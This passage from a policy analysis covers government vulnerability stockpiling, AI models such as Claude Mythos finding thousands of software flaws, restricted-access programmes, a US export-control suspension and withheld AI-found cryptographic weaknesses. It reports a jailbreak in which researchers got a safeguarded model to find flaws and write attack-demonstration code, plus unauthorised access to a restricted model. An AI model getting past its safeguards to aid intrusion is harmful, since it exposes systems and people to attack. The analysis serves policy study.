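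The rediscovery rate can change the board's decision. Suppose keeping a flaw secret for a year is worth 10 to the government, and a rival who found it would cause harm of 100. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7%, the expected harm is 5.7, so the board should keep the flaw. At Android's rate, the expected harm is 21.9, so it should disclose the flaw. Ablon and Bogart say that keeping flaws makes more sense if they are plentiful, because fixing one leaves attackers with many others, or if they are very hard to find, because a rival is unlikely to find the same one. But the argument leaves out theft. A thief can take much of a government's stockpile at once, and EternalBlue suggests that 100 may be far too low for the worst cases.

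Outsiders cannot tell how well the board judges such cases. Herr and colleagues complained in 2017 that the government revealed very little about how many flaws it held or what kind they were. The government later disclosed that it had reported 39 flaws in 2023, including 10 that it had previously decided to keep, but it has not said how many it still holds.

Since September 2021, China has required any company that learns of a flaw in one of its digital products to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, usually before a patch exists. The rules also restrict researchers from publishing a flaw before the patch is ready, and from telling foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software package, and told the foundation that maintains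 it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the American policy institute IAPS, the Chinese system passes new flaws to the state, which either has them fixed or keeps them for attacks.

The American process covers only vulnerabilities that the government has already found or bought. Under the Chinese rules, a company that uses AI to check its own products must report every flaw it finds to the ministry within two days. The Chinese state could therefore build a stockpile from the flaws that companies find, as long as it exploits each one before the company's customers install the patch.

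### What AI models found in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would supply only to chosen organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team at the company had used the model to search for software flaws over the previous weeks. The model found thousands that it rated high or critical in severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were 10 or 20 years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch at the time of the announcement.

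BUSBY's 207 exploits took 14 years of work. The comparison favors the model, since most of its findings were flaws and not finished exploits, but the difference in cost is still large. A thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. The ages of the flaws also cast doubt on older estimates of lifetimes. RAND's average of 6.9 years comes from a period when people searched with much weaker tools, and a model may find within a month a flaw that people missed for decades.

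In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay published that April on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that Anthropic had not said how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. The company has since published figures that mostly answer this objection. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from its models by 2 November and confirmed 94% of them. Anthropic sends the most serious findings for review first, so the confirmed share could differ among the rest.

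Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 97. By November it had reported 5,087 and they had patched 629. The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws still without a patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explained that many of the flaws had been reported only recently, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised the company for withholding details. Anthropic's explanation seems adequate for May, when the reports were new, but less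 so for November.

Large organisations that can repair their own code have done better. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's previous model. Any intelligence agency that held one of those flaws can no longer use it against updated copies of Firefox.

Finding a flaw is one part of breaking into an organisation, and models have become better at the rest too. In April, according to IAPS, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, designed by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small company networks with weak security without human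 help. Anthropic reported that by May the model had also completed the institute's other simulation, which it had failed in April. More computing power also helped. In some of the institute's tests, letting models process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million improved their performance by up to 59%.

### Faster collection against faster repair

AI can fill a stockpile faster, but it can also empty one faster when other people use it to search the same software. If a holder adds F new flaws and loses a share r of its stock each year, the stockpile eventually settles at F / r. If AI raised the number of flaws a holder finds each year from 57 to 570, and other people's use of AI raised the yearly loss from 5.7% to a hypothetical 50%, the stockpile would settle at 1,140 flaws instead of 1,000.

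| | Others search without AI | Others search with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Holder finds 57 a year | 1,000 flaws | 114 flaws |
| Holder finds 570 a year | 10,000 flaws | 1,140 flaws |

When everyone has AI, the stockpile ends up about as large as it was before, although most of the flaws in it are less than two years old. A holder gains much more if its rivals and targets lack the same tool. Its stockpile would double to about 2,000 flaws in two years, though it would take decades to approach 10,000. How long the holder has exclusive access therefore matters more than how good the model is at searching.

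Anthropic came close to holding such a stockpile in 2026, apparently without wanting one. By November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and it had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers. Maintainers mostly did not know about the remaining candidates, which numbered almost 33,000. Some are false alarms and many are minor, but the collection is presumably far larger than any the NSA had in 2017. Anthropic intends to have the flaws repaired, but a thief could use them in attacks, and the theft of EternalBlue shows how much damage a single flaw can do.

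There is little evidence so far that others are finding the same flaws. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger five months after the April announcement and found that Anthropic had marked only 2 findings as duplicates. Maintainers had heard about fewer than a tenth of the findings by then, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245 others, some of which may also have been duplicates. The count also leaves out flaws that others have found and kept secret. Still, it does not suggest that the rediscovery rate has already reached 50%.

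Weaker models, however, can find some of the same flaws. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller models that anyone can use, according to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*. Finding a flaw that someone has already described is probably easier than finding a new one, so this result is little evidence of how often two separate searches will happen to find the same flaw. The same essay predicts that defenders will gain in the long run, because a developer who fixes a flaw removes it permanently and can check new code before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues also expect this, but say attackers could have the advantage at first.

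That seems right for browsers and phones, which have well-funded developers and install updates automatically. It is much more doubtful for the machinery that runs power grids, water plants and factories. In a survey that IAPS cites, only 15% of organisations with such equipment applied patches at least once a month, and some of the equipment is so old that its makers no longer issue patches. A stockpile of flaws in industrial systems could last for years after AI had removed the flaws in Firefox. It would also be more useful in a conflict, since a government could use it to threaten another country's electricity supply.

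A state with enough computing power may eventually stop stockpiling vulnerabilities. IAPS suggests that it could instead run a specialised model against a target's particular software whenever it needed a way in. Rediscovery would then matter much less, because the state would not have to keep any one flaw secret for long. There would also be fewer stored flaws for a thief to steal or a review board to consider, and the main secret to protect would be the model.

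## Restricted access to Claude Mythos and its successors

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model to about 50 organisations it had chosen. Over the following months, the American government became more involved in deciding who could use Anthropic's strongest models. For two weeks in June, no customer could use the two newest.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Anthropic's newest and strongest models |
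|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 chosen organisations (Mythos Preview) |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and chosen organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | No customers |
| 26 June | Over 100 American companies and agencies (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) |
| 6 October | Security teams that apply and qualify (Mythos 5.1) |
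| November | The public (Fable 5.2) and vetted organisations (Mythos 5.2) |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its restricted-access programme Project Glasswing. It had 11 launch partners, all based in the United States: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

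Anthropic said it restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It expected other developers to have similar models soon, and some of those developers might not be careful about who used them. It wanted the companies whose software everyone relies on to fix the flaws in that software first. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to sell equally capable models widely once it could block their most dangerous uses. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

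Some government agencies also had the model, including the UK AI Security Institute, which tested it in April. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), two sources said the NSA was using it, although the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, was calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The department had moved to cut the company off in February, after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. It is unclear how the NSA was using Mythos Preview. The agency defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and the model would be useful for both.

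Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This seems a reasonable way to ration a scarce defensive tool, though it favours large organisations over small ones that may be easier to attack. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, so its 200 or so partners were a tiny fraction of those with a use for the model.

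### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI restricted access less. In February it had started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that let people who proved their identity use its models for security work with fewer refusals. A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those who passed the strictest checks could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to help with tasks that the ordinary model might refuse. Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

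The difference between the companies was smaller than this remark implies. OpenAI also initially limited its most permissive model to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants in the wider programme. All 17 are American, most are large banks or security companies, and five were also launch partners in Project Glasswing. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received GPT-5.4-Cyber for testing.

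By May OpenAI had three levels of access to its next model, GPT-5.5, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use it for tasks such as analysing malware, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised test attacks.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, its nearest competitor, also seems to have lasted only weeks or months. *The Making of a Mythos*, a paper from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 showed hacking abilities comparable to those of Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, so by this measure Anthropic's exclusivity ended within about three weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement. But Anthropic had been using its model privately for some weeks before the announcement,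 and Axios still described OpenAI as slightly behind in June. Organisations outside both companies' programmes had to wait longer for these capabilities.

### Unauthorised users on the first day

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They were still using it regularly when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems.

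This is a bad sign for how well such limits hold. The intruders appear to have been curious hobbyists, and a foreign intelligence service would have more skill and patience. It would also keep quiet, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such service has gained access. Every partner and supplier with access is another possible way in, and Anthropic had roughly quadrupled the number of partners by June.

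But as far as is known, the group did not get a copy of the model's trained parameters, so Anthropic could end the intrusion by closing an account. The NSA, by contrast, could not take EternalBlue back once the Shadow Brokers had published it. An intruder could still keep any flaws found before losing access, and two weeks is long enough to find many with a model like this one.

### The June order on early government access

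President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June, the same day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary scheme, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

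The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still saw it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release, and noted that it created many permanent structures for a voluntary scheme.

Under the order, the government may be the only party outside the company with a new model for up to 30 days. During a review, the NSA could presumably repeat Anthropic's own search for software flaws, and would then know about any it found before any defender could look for them. The order requires "appropriate" limits on how the government uses the models, but leaves the details to the scheme's designers. Outsiders don't know whether those limits rule out searching for flaws to exploit, and this is probably the most important unknown about the scheme.

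### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems checked each request. They passed requests about hacking, distillation, and most biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the checks on cybersecurity. Anthropic planned to add more partners "in consultation with the US government".

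Three days later, Anthropic received an export control order requiring it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it shut the models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that the Commerce Department had sent it.

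Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner, had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specifics and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

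Anthropic later tested whether eight other models could reproduce the demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could. The company had an obvious interest in this result. But the order left Anthropic's other models on sale, including several that had reproduced the demonstration, so it did little to keep that ability from foreigners. Officials may have acted hastily on an alarming report, or worried that the jailbreak would lead to worse ones.

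Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public could use it from the next day. Glasswing's foreign partners waited longest because Anthropic was still negotiating over their access.

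Anthropic made concessions during those weeks. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, lend staff to help with testing, and set aside computing power for government research. These promises cover much of the voluntary scheme. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its products at will.

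### One model with two levels of access

By autumn Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's approach. On 6 October it let security teams apply for one of three levels of access, and it placed existing Glasswing members in one of them. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which again share an underlying model. Fable is for the public, while security and life science organisations can apply for Mythos.

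For most work, Fable, the public version, is as good as Mythos, the restricted one. Their scores in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* differ only on tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. On a test of scientific research, for example, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The gap is much larger for hacking. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards stopped it from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tests.

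Prices also fell. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the original price of Mythos Preview. A company that wanted to profit from exclusivity would have charged its few clients more. Anthropic seems to have restricted access mainly for the reasons it gave, although the publicity probably helped its business.

### Screening behind closed doors

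The government's role in these decisions became harder to follow after June. Tucker (2026) reported on 7 August that many details of the new process remained confidential (*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

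On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, on the news site Axios, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and had asked developers to pause some research on breaking encryption. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He called the government's involvement smart and proactive, but could not explain why officials kept it hidden.

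His report doesn't name or date the models, or explain what a rejection involves. The total could include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose withdrawal was public. If the rest of the account is right, the government has been stopping releases under a scheme that gives it no formal power to do so. In June, the government used export controls to take one developer's product off the market within hours, which gives competitors a strong reason to agree when officials ask them to hold a model back.

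Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic could dispute the June order in public and test other models to show that the reported ability was common. Outsiders can't do this for a model they don't know exists. Meanwhile, the government may have used a model it has told the developer not to sell, and the developer may keep using it internally.

### What clients gained over everyone else

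Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about two months. Much of the benefit went to other people, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, every organisation that installs the update is safer, whether or not it has used Mythos. Restricted access can therefore produce large absolute gains for outsiders when the software is widely used.

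Restricted access helps outsiders much less with software they wrote themselves. Suppose two banks each have 120 serious flaws in their own programs and can repair 15 a month, and attackers will get an equally good model in eight months. If one bank gets access now and the other gets it four months later, the first can repair all its flaws in time, but the second will still have 60 when attackers get their model. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months of June, so a delay of a few months could use up much of the available time.

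India illustrates the problem. MP-IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos* describes how Indian banks have built layers of specialised software around old central systems that are difficult to change. American partners in Glasswing have no reason to search that software for vulnerabilities. JPMorganChase was a partner from the first day. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's main payment network, and the payments company Paytm asked Anthropic and the American government for early access, but the government had by then stopped Anthropic from adding organisations to Glasswing. It later relaxed that restriction.

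MP-IDSA objects that a private company was deciding which other private companies got access, with no law or treaty to govern its choices and nobody to hold it accountable. It adds that most of these companies already had strong security. India could buy access, but the seller or its government can withdraw it at any time, as happened to every foreign customer of Fable 5 on 12 June. If India worked through Indian technology companies that partner with Microsoft and Google, the foreign companies would still control the most valuable knowledge. Replacing foreign software would take many years. MP-IDSA is more hopeful about India adapting its own or openly available models, since cheaper models had already produced findings similar to those of Mythos.

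The paper also acknowledges that access alone would not solve India's problem. Indian organisations have been slow to install patches, and a list of thousands of flaws might overwhelm them. Using Mythos on the payment network would also expose the network's code to a foreign system, which conflicts with India's policy of keeping sensitive data within the country. Exclusion from Glasswing probably harmed India less than the public alarm suggested, at least in the short run.

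Companies outside Glasswing that compete with partners such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had a commercial complaint. Early use of the best model could help the partners improve their security products and win customers, while these competitors had to rely on weaker models or apply to OpenAI. There seems to be no public evidence that this shifted much business, and the early-access period was short. The advantage would grow if each new model went to the same clients first.

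### Who should choose the clients

The security case for some limit on access in April was strong. Patches take time, so giving attackers and defenders the model on the same day would have favoured the attackers. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, shared this concern and warned in June that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI's restrictions on its own permissive models suggest that it also accepted the basic argument, whatever it thought of Anthropic's list.

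That leaves open who should draw up the list. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from a Washington policy institute, grants that a temporary restriction on Mythos may have been right. Its main concern is that repeated restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and draw attention away from repairing weak systems. It adds that officials could use export controls to punish a company that defies them. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms a few months before the June order. Bove cites a Politico report that the company had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

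The evidence that the order was a punishment is circumstantial. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, and the NSA kept using Anthropic's model during the dispute with the Pentagon. But the suspicion is hard to dismiss, because nobody published a standard for judging the order. A published test for when a model is too dangerous to sell, applied to every developer, would make favouritism much easier to detect. The classified NSA benchmark does not do this, because excluded companies and foreign governments cannot check it.

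Developers can also use safeguards to favour themselves. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic told users when it passed a question about hacking to a weaker model, but not when it switched models because it suspected distillation. AI researchers complained that the company was secretly giving them worse answers. Two days later, it apologised and made the switch visible. Blocking distillation protects a developer's lead as well as the public, so outsiders have more reason to distrust it than a block on requests for hacking tools.

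The Stimson essay argues that the June order showed foreign governments how easily the United States could cut them off, and that some may choose Chinese AI as a result. Switching seems more likely for countries such as India, which had to ask for access, than for Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested the models before most companies had them. If enough countries switched, controls meant to protect the American lead would give Chinese developers more customers and more money for research.

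## The unpublished cryptography findings of 2026

Restricting access to a model does not control what its developer has already discovered with it. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the American government but did not publish the details. This is the clearest case so far of a withheld result in AI. Outsiders know about it mainly from short official statements, anonymous sources and informed guesses.

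### From private talks to a public warning

The companies had been talking to the government since the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The NSA asked AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to pause their cryptography research. Sources told Reuters that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's stopped in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further research to be done by a small team that coordinated closely with it. OpenAI's chief research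 officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to a 30 November report by The Information quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand a future quantum computer. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the advice. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that British officials also confirmed that an undisclosed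 discovery existed.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The next day, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering new rules for this kind of research.

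On 30 November, Anthropic had also published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers found the results interesting but not a threat to encryption in use. According to the joint statement, the unpublished weaknesses are unrelated to these papers.

### Which encryption is weaker

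The NSA told operators to look for several older methods, including elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026) inferred from this in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the widely used 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519, were broken or much weaker than people had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less confident, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and the new advice might have looked the same without any discovery. But Schneier (2026) reported in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken.

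The main alternative to elliptic curves is RSA. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people after a private briefing to assume that both were at risk. But the NSA still accepts RSA as a stopgap, which suggests that the 256-bit curves are the more urgent problem.

In elliptic-curve cryptography, a user picks a secret number n, adds together n copies of a fixed point on a curve, and publishes the resulting point. A computer can calculate that point quickly even when n is enormous, but working backwards to n is very slow. For a 256-bit curve, the best published method takes about 2^128 steps.

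Cryptographers call a method broken if an attack takes noticeably fewer steps than they expected, even if the attack is still impractical. The table shows how long one key would last against a hypothetical data centre performing a quadrillion (10^15) steps a second.

| Steps needed | Time to find one key |
|---|---|
| 2^128 (no known weakness) | 11 quadrillion years |
| 2^100 | 40 million years |
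| 2^80 | 38 years |
| 2^70 | 14 days |
| 2^60 | 19 minutes |

An attack that needed 2^100 steps would be a major scientific result with no practical use, whereas one that needed 2^70 would be valuable to an intelligence agency. Nobody outside the companies and the people they have briefed seems to know where on this scale the findings fall. Valsorda suggests "immediate and widespread" could describe an attack so expensive that only a few organisations could run it. This would fit what the companies reportedly told the government about computing power.

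### Reading old messages and forging new signatures

Anyone with a practical attack could use it to read messages recorded years earlier. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to decrypt later. Suppose an intelligence agency has recorded an embassy's messages since January 2020, and the embassy changes its encryption in June 2027. The agency cannot read later messages, but it can still decrypt seven and a half years of recordings. Some of that material, such as old travel plans, will be worthless by then, but an informant's name may still be useful.

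The computation needed for each key limits how much the holder can read. Web connections usually use a new key each time, so at 14 days per key the data centre could unlock about 27 recorded conversations a year, and the holder would have to know which ones mattered. The holder could read far more if it could do most of the calculation once and reuse it for other keys, a possibility that int08h raises.

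Elliptic curves also protect digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. One stolen signing key could be worth more than thousands of recorded conversations. Certificate authorities, for example, vouch for the identity of websites, and anyone who worked out an authority's secret key could pose as a bank or an email provider to every browser that trusted it. Bitcoin owners use signatures to authorise payments. The day after the warning, four wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, safer addresses.

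Migration ends the ability to forge, because browsers and other software stop accepting the old keys. Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to int08h. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their migrations forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Anyone holding the attack would lose some of their best targets within months, but would keep whatever they had already recorded and access to every organisation that was slow to migrate.

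Many will be slow to adopt the defence. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that President Trump had earlier set the end of 2030 as the deadline for critical federal systems. Hurst points out that some national security equipment has to run for decades. Every year of delay gives the holder another year in which the attack works, whereas in the diffusion argument slow adoption gives society time to adjust.

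### What two discoveries show about the length of a monopoly

GCHQ and IBM kept their discoveries of the 1970s secret and stayed years ahead of outsiders. But Anthropic and OpenAI both made theirs "in recent months", so if either had kept its finding secret to exploit it alone, it might have been the only one to have it for a very short time.

This is weak evidence about how long such a monopoly would usually last. It is unclear from the joint statement whether the companies found the same weakness. If they found different ones, each may still have had a monopoly on its own finding. The companies are also very similar: they recruit from the same pool of researchers, train their models in similar ways, have huge computing budgets, and were both deliberately testing what their models could do against encryption. A discovery that comes easily to one is likely to come easily to the other, so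 their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated groups would be.

It is even harder to say when a Chinese developer would find the same thing. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Schneier expects a pause in American research to help for a few months, until openly available models catch up. But a model that matches an American one on general tests three months later may not make the same discovery by then, especially if the discovery took an unusual amount of computing power. Rivals also know more than they did in November, because the NSA could not tell defenders what to replace without indicating roughly where the problem was, and Valsorda published his inference the same day.

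They probably had reason to look anyway, since Pimpale had warned in September that AI might undermine the mathematics behind public-key encryption (*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, 2026).

The NSA may also have known about the weakness for years. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, notes that the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015 but kept P-384. He argues that if the attack had surprised the agency, it could hardly have been confident that larger curves would not soon be vulnerable too. On this theory, the NSA had a monopoly on the attack for over a decade, until AI rediscovered it. The evidence is thin, since an agency protecting top-secret documents might prefer larger curves simply out of caution. Soghoian observes that only people with access to classified information could settle the question.

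### The NSA's proposed rules

The NSA has shared draft rules with AI companies, according to Geo News. People in the industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might get to see any significant code-breaking result first. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not determine whether the government meant to make the rules mandatory, or who would enforce them.

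Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption, VandeHei reports. The companies are largely responsible for their own security, and a mathematical attack might fit into a short document. OpenAI's Sam Altman has publicly supported government control of code-breaking research, calling it a "huge national security issue" and saying the government had correctly decided that it should determine "who sees what when".

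Critics doubt that secrecy would hold. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, wrote in December that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that attempts to break cryptography strengthen it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement while restricting access to their own findings. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that leading companies and independent experts also think controls on this research would harm national security.

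The rules would cause problems even if they worked. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results once the government classified them. Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, at a time when defenders badly needed to know which other methods were weak.

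Soghoian is probably right about the long run, but officials may only need a delay. If the most important systems migrate by the middle of 2027, keeping other states from learning of an attack until then would prevent a good deal of harm. This is a stronger reason to guard the existing findings closely than to stop looking for new ones, since a pause in American research would not slow a foreign developer making progress on its own.

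The first look is harder to justify on defensive grounds alone. As with early access to new models, the NSA could use its head start to spy, here by reading other countries' messages before they changed their encryption. It warned the public in December, although this somewhat reduced its own ability to spy. But at least two companies already knew of weaknesses, and officials feared theft, so silence would have been risky. The agency might stay silent if a single company brought it a result that nobody else seemed close to finding.

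### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Reuters describes a clearance requirement as potentially the most stringent American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s. At that time, the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, and developers needed a licence to export it. Exported products often had to use 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while giving officials a way to obtain the keys. The chip sold poorly, and in 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed how users could get around the official access.

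US export rules could not contain encryption software because it was so easy to copy. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and it soon spread overseas. The federal government investigated him for three years but never charged him. Phil Karn, an engineer, found that he could freely export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which contained printed programs, but needed a licence to send the same code abroad on a floppy disk. Foreign companies could also write their own encryption software, so American firms lost sales while other countries got strong products anyway. The government eased the rules in 2000.

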